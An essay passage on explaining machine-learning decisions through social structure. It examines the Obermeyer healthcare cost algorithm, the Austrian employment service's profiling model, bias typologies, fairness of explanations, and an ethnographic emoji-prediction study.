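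Haslanger accepts that Lisa's choice to leave her job was free and rational. But that choice doesn't explain why she left and Larry didn't, or why she left instead of paying for childcare. Her position in the family and the labour market explains both. It would also explain the choice of another woman, Mona, who grew up in very different circumstances but has the same options.

Haslanger compares this to a dog treat inside a ball that rolls into a gully. Someone could trace every movement of the treat, but it is more useful to say that the treat was in the ball. That explanation would still hold if the throw had been higher or the wind stronger.

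Haslanger stipulates that Larry and Lisa have the same abilities and no prejudices, so the example shows that a social structure could sustain a pay gap without differences in talent or preferences. It doesn't show how much of the actual pay gap arises this way, or that preferences play no part. Researchers would need evidence about real couples to establish either point.

She also uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which is helpful for machine learning. Clyde stands up when the queen enters the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stands at that moment. The etiquette that applies to her subjects is the structuring cause, which explains why he stands rather than, say, claps. In the hiring system, the applicant's gap triggers the deduction, and the company's attribution identifies only this trigger. The structuring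 cause is whatever made the model deduct points for gaps, which happened before the applicant applied.

### The argument for socio-structural explanation

Smart and Kasirzadeh, who wrote their paper at Google Research, argue that explaining a model's outputs sometimes requires what they call a socio-structural explanation. Their reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation answers a why-question, so whether it is adequate depends on the question.
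2. When models make decisions of social importance, people ask why a model treats one group worse than another.
3. In some of these cases, social structures are part of the answer, because they shaped the data and the developers' choices.
4. Attribution and other methods that examine only the model describe how its outputs depend on its inputs and internal workings.
5. Therefore, in some of these cases, an adequate explanation has to include social structures outside the model.

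This modest conclusion follows from the premises. Smart and Kasirzadeh say that structural explanations aren't always useful, and that highlighting the important pixels may be enough for a model that tells cats from dogs. The argument depends most on its third premise, which someone has to establish separately for each model. *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that explanations may not reside in the model at all, but emerge from the interaction of models, people, data and tools. Smart and Kasirzadeh don't need this claim, since they accept that methods that examine only the model are valuable for some questions.

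They also suggest that structural explanations can make explanations of machine learning sounder and more stable. This is partly right. In the earlier example with two nearly identical columns, retraining could shift the whole attribution from the employment gap to the pension gap. People who care for relatives often leave paid work and so end up with both gaps, which explains why carers score lower whichever column the model uses. Like the explanation of the treat by the ball, this explanation still holds when the details change. But it doesn't make the attribution more stable, and the applicant can't learn from it which column counted against her.

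### Penalties for career gaps

Smart and Kasirzadeh illustrate the argument with an invented model that recommends men over women for senior executive jobs at a technology company. For one pair of candidates, SHAP gives the man +0.4 for ten years of leadership experience and the woman +0.2 for seven. Auditors then discover that the model also deducts 0.1 per year for career gaps longer than six months, and that women have more and longer gaps.

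| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a gap | 40% | 10% |
| Average length of gap, among those with one | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Average penalty, among those with one | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average penalty, among all candidates | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last row is the share with a gap multiplied by the average penalty among them, so the rule penalizes women by 0.09 more than men on average. The auditors can also split this difference into the part due to women having gaps more often and the part due to their gaps being longer. If women had gaps as often as they do now but as short as men's, their average penalty would be 0.04. If they had gaps as rarely as men but as long as they are now, it would be 0.025. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders in which these changes could occur, and assigns 0.0525 of the difference to frequency and 0.0375 to length.

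None of this requires any knowledge of society beyond the percentages. The figures would be the same whether the women had been raising children, been made redundant or been travelling the world. The structural account explains the difference between the 40% and the 10%, which Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute to norms that place most of the responsibility for childcare on women.

If this explanation is right, affordable childcare should reduce the difference even if nobody changes the model. The explanation also affects what a gap is evidence of. Lisa has a gap and Larry doesn't, although they are equally able and committed, so it would be a mistake to infer weak commitment from her gap. This doesn't prove that the penalty is unjustified, because skills can go out of date whatever the reason for the absence. To find out, the company would have to compare the performance of executives with and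 without gaps.

The other structural explanations in the example are weaker. The auditors find that 85% of the executives in the training data are men, and Smart and Kasirzadeh take this as a sign that the company favoured men. But if 85% of the applicants were also men, the company chose men and women at the same rate. The figure might still reflect exclusion at an earlier stage, such as education or promotion, but the auditors would need different evidence to show that.

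Smart and Kasirzadeh also criticise the model for not using location, because caring duties limit how far many women can travel to work. A model that doesn't use location can't directly penalise anyone for it. Limited travel could lower women's scores only through a feature the model does use, such as the seniority of their previous jobs, and the example doesn't include such a link.

Smart and Kasirzadeh say that structural explanations make new interventions possible. Their proposals include capping the credit for continuous experience at 0.2 and having a person review any candidate who loses more than 0.2 mainly because of gaps. The review would cover the average woman with a gap, who loses 0.25, but not the average man with one, who loses 0.10. An engineer could have thought of either measure after seeing the table. The structural account is more useful for deciding whether the company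 should adopt them.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is a real commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, algorithms of this type were applied to about 200 million people a year. One of the four researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, had also run the experiment with names on résumés.

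The programmes offered patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These are expensive, so hospitals used a risk score to decide who should get them. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, although the hospital wanted to know who needed care.

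The researchers had data from 2013 to 2015 on insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The data included diagnoses and laboratory results, so the researchers could compare each risk score with the patient's actual health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

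However, the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions.

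Across the whole sample, Black patients cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses, 1.90 against 1.20. Their average risk score was also slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. Someone who looked only at these averages might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Smart and Kasirzadeh write that Black patients have lower costs on average, but in this sample that is true only at equal levels of illness.

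To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated an algorithm without the gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

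### The wrong target

An attribution over the algorithm's inputs could have been entirely correct and still missed this fault, because the fault is in the hospital's use of predicted costs as a measure of need, not in any input. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but the health system spent $10,000 on one last year and $8,200 on the other. If spending stays the same, an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will score the second patient $1,800 lower. If it predicts from past costs, an attribution that uses the first patient as the reference will assign the whole −$1,800 to past costs. The prediction is then correct, and the attribution is faithful to the algorithm.

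Smart and Kasirzadeh say that explanations of the model alone would probably highlight the importance of the cost feature without exposing the racial bias behind it. Past costs were among the inputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to the use of future costs as the target. Removing past costs from the inputs would therefore not have fixed the bias. Developers would still be training the algorithm to predict spending, and it could do so from the remaining inputs, such as procedures and medications, which also reflect how much care people received.

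Obermeyer and colleagues tested the role of the target directly. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only what each predicted. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
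|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found expensive and unhealthy patients reasonably well, so any of them might have looked acceptable on accuracy alone. But changing what the model predicted from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected.

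The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the existing inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and costs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

An attribution could have helped once someone had measured health. An analyst could, for instance, have divided the difference between predicted cost and predicted illness among the inputs to see which ones accounted for it. But by then she would already have suspected that the target was the problem.

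The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with medical records, not by applying social theory. Knowing that Black Americans face barriers to care would have been a good reason to make that comparison earlier, and it helps to explain why spending differs among equally sick patients. But the manufacturer could reduce the bias by 84% without determining which barriers matter most.

The model that rejected the applicant may have the same fault, since it predicts invitations to interview and not performance in the job.

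### Structure as a cause

A critic might say that this is ordinary causal analysis, in which sex affects who looks after children, childcare affects career gaps, and career gaps affect scores. "Structure" would then be an inflated term for a few causal links.

Ross largely accepts this and builds a causal account of structural explanation. She keeps Haslanger's idea that structures constrain people, but rejects the idea that structures explain people's behavior in the way a whole explains its parts. Jason is part of his family, his church and the population of Earth, but none of these explains why he lost his job. And nobody can move the ball without moving the treat inside it, so it is hard to see the ball's location as a cause of the treat's location.

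On her account, a structure is a cause that limits what other causes can bring about. She uses another of Dretske's examples, a switch that someone has wired to either a light or a bell. The wiring determines whether pressing the switch produces light or sound. Jason's wish to get to work is like the switch. When the bus was running, acting on that wish got him to the factory on time, but after the city cancelled the service, it no longer could.

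The critic is therefore probably right that structural explanation isn't a separate type, and Smart and Kasirzadeh overstate its novelty when they call it a third type. But this only slightly weakens their argument, because a causal analyst still has to include the social structures. The hiring records don't include the local price of childcare or the pay of applicants' partners.

Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend causal models for finding discrimination, and they too want modellers to state their assumptions about unobserved variables. In one of their diagrams, structural racism is an unobserved variable that affects the quality of a defendant's lawyer. They advise modellers to rely on social scientists to decide where the arrows go. A causal analysis that followed this advice would be a structural explanation, even if it weren't called one. The constructivists discussed earlier would still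 object to drawing arrows between sex and the practices that partly constitute it.

### From groups to single decisions

Structural explanations seem to be about groups, but the applicant wants to know why the company rejected her. In Smart and Kasirzadeh's example, 60% of the women have no career gap, so childcare norms can't explain through the gap penalty why any of them was rejected. Those norms also don't explain the gap of a woman who took two years off to sail round the world. In the hospital data, the $1,801 figure is an average, and some Black patients will have cost more than equally ill white patients.

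Haslanger accepts that a structural explanation treats a person as an example of a type. It can still apply to an individual if there is evidence that she occupied the relevant position. In Garfinkel's example, the curve explains one student's grade because she was in the class. To explain the applicant's gap structurally, someone would have to establish that her father needed care, that the family couldn't pay for it and that her brother earned more than she did. The attribution then explains how the model used the gap, so together the two explanations connect her family's circumstances to her score.

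The objection is valid against anyone who skips that evidence. A company that told every rejected woman that her score reflected society's expectations about childcare would be making a claim about her life without having looked at it.

### Several structures for the same scores

The average penalties of 0.10 and 0.01 are consistent with many social explanations. Norms may lead women to look after children. Couples may sacrifice the lower salary, whoever earns it. Employers may push out women who become pregnant, and women may work more often in industries with frequent redundancies. Haslanger's biologistic and individualistic explanations could also account for similar figures. No attribution can show which explanation is right, because the model receives only the length of the gap.

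Obermeyer and colleagues describe two broad reasons spending in the hospital data could differ between equally sick Black and white patients. Poverty can keep insured people from getting care if they lack transport or can't leave work. Race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of them. The study wasn't designed to measure how much each contributes.

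Researchers can often choose between competing social explanations by finding cases where they predict different things. If couples sacrifice the lower salary, fathers should take most of the long breaks in families where the mother earns more. If norms are responsible, mothers should take most of them even in those families. For health care, Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. This suggests that relations between doctors and patients matter, though it doesn't rule out a role for poverty as well.

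This is the most serious objection because it applies to how structural explanations are often written. In the hiring example, Smart and Kasirzadeh go straight from the percentages to the norms that supposedly produced them, which they can do because they invented the company. An auditor of a real company would have calculated the percentages correctly but not tested the explanation of what produced them, and the precision of the percentages could easily make that explanation look better supported than it is.

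### Whether structure excuses the developer

Smart and Kasirzadeh write that the health algorithm discriminates because its makers designed and deployed it in a system with longstanding racial inequities. A manufacturer might welcome this explanation, because if centuries of injustice produced the bias, perhaps no one at the company did anything wrong.

Garfinkel's "rather than what?" separates two questions about the model that predicted total costs. The first is why only 14.1% of its high-risk group were Black, rather than the 26.7% under the model that predicted chronic conditions. The data for both came from the same health system, with the same history, so the difference comes from the choice of target and not from the system's inequities. The second question is why predicting costs put Black patients at a disadvantage at all, rather than treating equally ill people alike. The answer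 is that the health system spends less on Black patients, which the developers didn't cause. A structural explanation excuses the developers only if someone uses the answer to the second question as an answer to the first.

How much blame the developers deserve is less clear. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of costs as the target reasonable on its face, since the programmes were partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry made the same choice. They also say that choosing the target is perhaps the most important decision in developing a predictive algorithm. A developer who chose costs before 2019 could say that the danger wasn't widely known, but that defence is much harder to make now.

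In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), Young proposes that people can have obligations of justice because they are connected to structural processes with unjust consequences. If so, the hospitals that bought the algorithm and the insurers whose data trained it may have duties to help correct it, even if they did nothing blameworthy. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model encourages people to play down culpability, such as that of American voters for continuing the Iraq war. The same worry applies to software companies, because a duty shared among everyone connected to a health system is easy to neglect. But the manufacturer also had its own duty, since it had chosen the target and could change it.

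## Deciding whether the model or society needs to change

Suppose feature attribution shows that a hiring model deducted 4 points from both Anna and Petra for a career gap. A clerk recorded Anna's maternity leave as unemployment, although she was still employed. Petra did leave work, to look after her father, and employers in her field are less likely to invite people who have done that to interviews. Correcting the records would restore Anna's points but wouldn't help Petra, whose record is already accurate. Helping Petra would require changing how the firm uses the score or how employers treat carers.

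### Two questions about the data

In *Bias does not equal bias* (2021), the mathematician and technology scholar Paola Lopez presents a typology for separating such cases. She first asks whether the data deviate systematically from what they are supposed to describe. If they do, she asks whether the deviation results directly from structural inequality.

| Do the data deviate? | Does structural inequality cause the deviation? | Type of bias | Remedy |
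|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Technical | Improve the data, the target variable or the model |
| Yes | Yes | Socio-technical | The same |
| No, they record an inequality correctly | – | Societal | Change how people use the system, or stop using it |

A thermometer next to a radiator reads too high. This is a technical bias, because no social inequality causes the error. Anna's record is an example of socio-technical bias if the firm's form had no entry for maternity leave. Petra's record is an example of societal bias.

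Lopez counts an inequality as structural only if it is tied to a feature that the local law protects against discrimination. This spares her from choosing among the many competing definitions of fairness. But a model that marks people down for having little schooling then has no undesirable bias in her sense, because Austrian law doesn't treat education as a protected feature. She concedes that the European and American laws she cites leave out poverty too. A legislature could therefore change whether a model counts as biased without any change in the data or in people's lives.

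### The Austrian employment service's algorithm

Lopez's main case is an algorithm that the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, announced in 2018. It estimated each job seeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into three groups. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, give the criteria:

- Group A had a chance of about 66% or more of working for at least 90 days in the next seven months. They would receive little support, since they would probably find work anyway.
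- Group C had less than a 25% chance of working for at least 180 days in the next two years. The AMS would pass them on to outside agencies.
- Group B was everyone else, and would receive the service's own support measures.

According to Wiener Zeitung's *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?*, a commentary that partly defended the plan, existing target groups such as older and long-term unemployed people would keep their priority. The three groups were therefore not the only basis for allocating support.

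The AMS published a simplified version of the model as a logistic regression, which adds up points for each entry and converts the total into a probability. The points are already an attribution, since they show how much each entry contributed to the total. Being a woman, being over 30, having a disability and lacking EU citizenship each lowered the total. Care duties also lowered it, but only for women.

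Lopez finds all three types of bias in this system. The AMS used pre-pandemic data to predict chances in a labour market that COVID-19 had transformed, which is a technical bias. The form offered only "male" and "female", although Austrian law recognises other genders, which is a socio-technical bias. The deduction for women is a societal bias, because women with otherwise identical entries had found work less often.

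The same deduction could help one woman and harm another. Suppose it lowers a woman's estimated chances by 5 percentage points. If her short-term chance was 68% before the deduction, she drops from group A to group B and gains support. If her long-term chance was 28% before the deduction, she drops from group B to group C and loses support. Lopez objects that the system would therefore support people with one disadvantage and send away those with several.

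She proposes changing how the AMS uses the estimates. For example, it could treat them as evidence of discrimination in the labour market and concentrate its support on group C. Nobody tried this. According to the supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), advisers were supposed to start using the system in January 2021, but the data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020. Eurofound (2025), an EU agency, reports that a court ruled in September 2025 that the system did not breach data protection law, because advisers kept the final decision. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had by then deleted the data and abandoned the project.

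### Testing whether the data are correct

A bias is societal only if the data are correct, so the data have to be checked. Achterhold and colleagues ran the first empirical test of the Austrian model. They rebuilt its version for young adults from the published points and used data on 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, keeping 30% of them for evaluation.

The model classified about two-thirds of these people correctly, but half of those it placed in group A did not find work. The differences and ratios that Achterhold and colleagues report imply that roughly 39% of the women and 30% of the men in this sample found work, while the model placed roughly 21% of the women and 2% of the men in group A. The model therefore exaggerated a real difference between women and men. Among people who did not find work, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be in group A, where they would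 have missed out on support.

The evaluation covers only about 200 people, and advisers may have helped some of them find work. It also doesn't test the deduction for women in the main model, since young adults had their own version. But it shows that a model can include a difference between groups and still get the size of that difference badly wrong. Similarly, even if the deduction for mothers was accurate, the model ignored any effect care duties had on fathers.

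Lopez expects that removing the protected categories or balancing the data would make such a model collapse. Achterhold and colleagues trained a new model and then reweighted its training data to reduce the influence of gender. The difference between the shares of women and men in group A fell from 30 to 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, so balancing gender alone did not make the model collapse. However, even a model that made as many mistakes about women as about men would have sent the people with the worst prospects elsewhere, so Lopez's objection to how the AMS planned to use the model still holds.

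### Recognition and redistribution

*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) combines Lopez's typology with the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory of justice. Fraser distinguishes between recognition, which concerns respect for people's identities, and redistribution, which concerns material resources. If a colleague talks down to a woman because of her gender, she has to mention gender to explain what is wrong, so she has a claim to recognition. Closing a gender pay gap requires redistribution, and if it succeeds, gender will matter less to what people earn.

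Fahimi and colleagues associate socio-technical bias with recognition and societal bias with redistribution. They leave out technical bias because structural inequality doesn't cause it. To diagnose a decision, they first ask whether its explanation shows that the model relied on an identity category, such as gender, or on a proxy for one. If it did, they ask whether its use of that category or proxy deviates from reality. They illustrate this with two invented decisions, in which a company and a bank turn SHAP's output into a short list of reasons.

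A company tells a rejected job applicant that three facts mattered most to its decision: she has less than three years' experience in the technology sector, she went to an all-female college, and she doesn't know Java. The college is clearly a proxy for gender, but classifying the bias takes knowledge of the training data and the law. Fahimi and colleagues suppose that the model learned from CVs that came mostly from men. They count the use of the college as a deviation because EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, and they classify the bias as socio-technical because they trace the deviation to gender inequality. The company can withdraw the model and retrain it on balanced data. The applicant or an advocacy group can use the explanation to help establish a presumption of discrimination in court, and the company then has to prove that it obeyed the law.

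The bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan mainly because she opened her oldest account ten years ago, has four credit cards and has no real estate loan. She can't tell from this list whether ten years is too long or too short. She would recognize that the missing loan could be a proxy for gender only if she knew that women have owned less property than men. Fahimi and colleagues regard real estate loans as a legal and accurate sign of financial reliability, so they classify the bias as societal. Correcting the data wouldn't help her, and they see no legal violation for her to challenge. The remedy is to change who owns property, which takes political action, though they add that the bank could decide not to use the system.

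The two examples apply different tests. In the credit case, Fahimi and colleagues compare the feature with the facts about borrowers. In the hiring case, they compare the model's behaviour with what the law requires. But a record that shows a company hiring few women can be accurate even if the company broke the law. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that one could equally call the hiring bias societal, because the model reflects the labour market. The company would have to stop discriminating under either label.

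The proposed repair also depends on a judgement about past decisions. Suppose the records cover 900 men, of whom the company hired 300, and 100 women, of whom it hired 10. Adding 800 artificial CVs from women would balance the numbers. But if the company marks only 10% of them as hired, a model that learns from both hires and rejections will still predict a 10% chance of being hired for women and a 33% chance for men. To remove the difference, the company has to mark a third of the women as hired, which means deciding that its earlier decisions were wrong.

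The classification of the credit case also needs checking. If women without a real estate loan repay as reliably as men with one, the feature misrepresents women's creditworthiness, and the bias is not purely societal. EU law on access to goods and services also restricts neutral criteria that put one sex at a disadvantage, unless the provider can justify them. The bank's use of the feature may therefore be harder to defend than the example suggests.

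### When past decisions made the record true

The missing real estate loan is a hard case for the distinction, because a bank may have caused it. Suppose that in 2005 a bank gave Paul a mortgage but refused one to Maria, who earned the same, because it gave less weight to women's earnings. Twenty years later, Paul owns a house he could sell if he ran into difficulty. Maria has paid rent since then, and her risk of default is higher than his. Her record is accurate, and so is the prediction based on it. Under Lopez's typology the bias is societal, even though a lender's decision produced the fact that now counts against Maria.

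Fahimi and colleagues mention this kind of feedback loop, in which people who already have assets find it easier to get credit. The more heavily lenders penalise applicants for never having had a real estate loan, the longer the inequality lasts, even if they treat men and women with the same record alike. Suppose 50% of men and 20% of women have ever had such a loan. Everyone who hasn't had one applies, and lenders approve 30% of these applicants regardless of gender. The shares rise to 65% and 44%, and the gap falls from 30 to 21 percentage points. If lenders approve only 10%, the gap falls to 27 points.

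The Austrian system could have had a similar effect. An evaluation that Lopez cites warned that the outside programmes for group C might be a "one-way street". If people in group C got less effective help and therefore found less work, later data would have confirmed the low estimates.

Someone could avoid calling Maria's case societal by changing what the data are supposed to describe. Her record accurately measures her risk today, but it is a misleading measure of how reliably she would have repaid a mortgage on Paul's terms. Lopez makes this kind of choice when she classifies the American healthcare algorithm as socio-technical, because its figures correctly measured costs but not need. She accepts that the boundaries between her categories are blurry and that drawing them is a normative act.

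The accuracy of a record therefore doesn't determine who should act. A bank that refused Maria unfairly can give less weight to the missing loan or offer her one now, though it can't fix the problem by correcting her data. Legislators can do more about property ownership in general, but the bank is still responsible for its own decision.

### What people need to act on an explanation

Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework requires an explanation, and that explanations are still far from guaranteed. They note that the European Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that fully automated credit assessments must come with meaningful information about the logic involved.

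People also need knowledge, time and money to act on an explanation. Fahimi and colleagues suggest that people share their explanations with civil society organisations, some of which already collect cases of algorithmic discrimination. This would help the bank's customer, who can't learn from her own refusal whether a missing loan affects women more often than men. But even a large collection of refusals would leave out the people the bank approved, so the organisation would still need data from the bank.

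Some limits come from the methods. SHAP can show that an entry for gender mattered, but not that the form allowed only two answers. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar person who received a different decision. It can reveal the form's limit because it can only replace "female" with "male". Explanations may also be less faithful for some groups than for others, and a company can manipulate them to make a model look fairer than it is. Both examples involve only gender, but a person's treatment may depend on a combination of categories, as in the Austrian system.

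Fahimi and colleagues also warn against relying on advice to individuals about how to get a better decision. Such advice, like telling Maria to take out a real estate loan, can make people responsible for circumstances they didn't create.

### Fair outcomes from unequal reasoning

So far the concern has been unfavourable decisions, but a model may also reach fair-looking decisions in an unfair way. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The bank approves both, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias. They propose that explanations should follow the same distribution for people with the same relevant features, whatever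 their group:

P(E | relevant features = x, group a) = P(E | relevant features = x, group b)

Here E is the explanation, such as a set of attributions. The Austrian system would probably have failed this condition, because a mother would have received a deduction for care duties, while a father with the same children and employment record would not.

A model can apply different rules to two groups and still give them the same average score. Suppose a bank scores group a by 2 × income − debt and group b by 3 × income − 2 × debt, with income and debt in tens of thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 4. If income and debt both average 4 in each group, the average score is 4 in both.

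| Applicant | Score in group a | Score in group b |
|---|---|---|
| Income 4, debt 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Income 4, debt 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Income 4, debt 6 | 2 | 0 |

The average score is 4 in both groups. If incomes and debts vary symmetrically around their averages, the bank also approves about half of each group. But each unit of debt lowers the score twice as much for people in group b.

Popoola and Sheppard claim that a model can satisfy every standard fairness criterion in its outputs and still reason unfairly. The example does not show this, because individual fairness, one of the criteria they list, requires similar outcomes for similar people, and the applicants with debts of 2 and 6 do not receive similar outcomes. If the scores matched for every combination of income and debt, the two groups' outputs would depend on these features in the same way. Any remaining unfairness would have to be in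 the model's internal steps, where comparing outputs could not detect it.

They also argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model reasons fairly. One reason is that other researchers have built discriminatory models whose SHAP and LIME explanations look harmless. Another is that whether a person's group affects her explanation is a causal question, and answering it requires causal assumptions as well as data.

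Attributions are better at detecting unequal reasoning than at ruling it out. In the example, if the average applicant is the reference, someone with an income of 4 and a debt of 4 gets zero for both features in both groups, so an auditor who checks only such people will find no difference between the groups. The inspector that Ferrara describes, which predicts people's groups from their Shapley values, would do better if it were given applicants with different debts. But if it failed, that might only mean that it was badly trained or had too few cases to learn from.

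Ferrara discusses the problem of small groups separately and proposes that auditors state the smallest difference their audit could detect. For example, when two groups of 20 people each have approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points, so finding no significant difference would be little evidence that the model approves both groups at similar rates.

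Some narrower claims can be certified. If the published Austrian points had been the exact model in use, anyone could have checked whether it contained a deduction for gender. With a more complicated model, an auditor can test whether gender affects the result in particular cases by changing only that entry. Neither check rules out proxies for gender.

Even a perfect check of Popoola and Sheppard's condition would depend on which features count as relevant. If loan history is relevant, the auditor compares Maria with men who have never had a real estate loan, and the bank may pass. If only income is relevant, the auditor compares Maria with men like Paul, and the attribution to the missing loan counts against the bank. To choose between these comparisons, the auditor has to decide whether the bank may hold the results of an unfair refusal against the person who was refused.

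## Interpreting what a feature means to people

A recruiter who reads that Petra left work to look after her father may admire her loyalty or conclude that her job came second. A structural explanation can account for why people in Petra's position leave work, but it doesn't determine how the recruiter interprets the gap in her employment. Interpretive social scientists study what acts, words and objects mean to the people involved, mostly by spending time with them, talking to them and closely reading what they write. Some researchers now argue that machine learning needs this kind of work too.

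### Winks and twitches

In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a thin description of a wink records only that an eyelid contracted, while a thick description includes what the person was doing, such as flirting, mocking someone or sharing a secret. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description the aim of ethnography, the study of people's lives through long contact with them. In *The Thick Machine* (2022), Munk, Olesen and Jacomy quote Geertz's test of an ethnographic account, which is whether it "sorts winks from twitches and real winks from mimicked ones".

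Geertz called this work explication. He contrasted it with explanation, by which he meant discovering cultural rules, a narrower sense than AI researchers give the word. He was arguing against the ethnoscientists of the 1960s, anthropologists who tried to write out these rules, such as those for ordering a drink in a foreign society. Anyone who followed a complete set could pass for a native. Geertz objected that a situation often has several overlapping meanings, even for the people in it, so there may be no single rule to find. He compared ethnography to reading a faded foreign manuscript with parts missing.

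An attribution score can be a thin description in Ryle's sense. Suppose a model rates comments on a town's Facebook page from angry to pleased, and someone writes "Brilliant, exactly what this town needed". The comment is sincere under a post about longer library hours but sarcastic under one announcing the end of the night bus. If the model receives only the comment, it gives the same rating in both cases, and "brilliant" might receive +2 each time. Both attributions are faithful, because the model uses the word in the same way.

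If the model also receives the post, the attribution to "brilliant" can change from one post to the other. If it does, the analyst would know that the model's use of the word depends on the post, but not whether the writer was bitter about the bus or playfully mocking the council.

### The Thick Machine

Munk and colleagues tried to use machine learning for explication. In 2016 Facebook introduced five emoji reactions as alternatives to the "like": love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Like a wink, a "haha" can express amusement, sarcasm or desperation.

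They collected comments from public Facebook pages in Denmark where the commenter had also reacted to the post with an emoji. They kept only pairs in which the post and the comment each had at least 50 characters, which left 700,000 pairs. "Love" was the most common reaction, so they deleted pairs at random until each reaction had 35,000, or 175,000 in total. Random guessing would then be right 20% of the time.

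The software turned each comment into a list of word weights, ignoring word order. A word received more weight if it was frequent in that comment and less if it was common across all comments. A neural network with two hidden layers learned from 80% of the comments to predict the writer's emoji. It predicted the emoji correctly for 51% of the remaining comments.

The human players were members of the lab, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users. They played on an arcade machine that stood on the lab's conference table for five days and had emoji buttons and green text on a black screen. The plain display left out some of the context that the network also lacked. The players made 188 guesses and got 52% right, though the paper's abstract gives 51% for both the players and the network.

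Munk and colleagues judge the results against different aims. The network and the players both do badly at passing for a Danish Facebook user, but the network does better at passing for one of the players, because it makes some of the same mistakes. Both predicted "angry" for 22% of the comments whose real reaction was "sad", and both almost never confused "love" with "angry". But the players recognised 82% of the "love" reactions and only 25% of the "wow" reactions, while the network's accuracy varied much less. The players also guessed "love" too often, perhaps because it is many times more common than the other reactions on the real Facebook.

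These comparisons are rough. With 188 guesses, the 95% margin of error on the players' accuracy is about 7 percentage points. If the reactions came up equally often, the players' 22% is about eight guesses.

Munk and colleagues are most interested in the third aim. An ethnographer starting fieldwork looks for situations that are hard to interpret, and they propose that the network's failures can help find them. The network correctly predicted "angry" for a comment telling a road authority to "cut the crap" and teach people to drive. The failures they print are harder to interpret. When a commenter mocked a Danish prince who had complained about his title, the network predicted "angry", but the writer had chosen "haha". Another commenter wrote that she would definitely run through a pile of autumn leaves because of the fabulous sound. The network predicted "love", but she had also chosen "haha".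 Munk and colleagues suggest that she felt silly admitting to a childish pleasure, but add that they don't know.

A wrong prediction can result from a model's limitations rather than from ambiguity. "Not bad, just good" and "not good, just bad" contain the same words, so a network that ignores word order can't distinguish them, although any reader can. Munk and colleagues concede that other classifiers detect satire well and might have correctly classified the cases theirs got wrong. The list of supposedly deep situations would then depend on which classifier they chose.

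A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a simple meaning either. One of their unambiguous examples is a reply to a charity that asked people to donate chickens to poor families. The writer asked how many "chickens" end up as fat salaries for management. The network correctly predicted "angry", but the comment is sarcastic, and much of the sarcasm comes from the quotation marks around "chickens". Irony can be predictable when people use it in familiar ways.

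The printed failures may not be typical. Munk and colleagues say they chose five at random, but the real reaction in all five was "haha". By their figures, "haha" accounts for about a fifth of the failures, so five random draws would all be "haha" roughly once in 3,000 tries. They probably drew only from failures with that reaction. The examples are therefore little help in explaining why the network confused "sad" with "angry", which it may often have done because people feel both.

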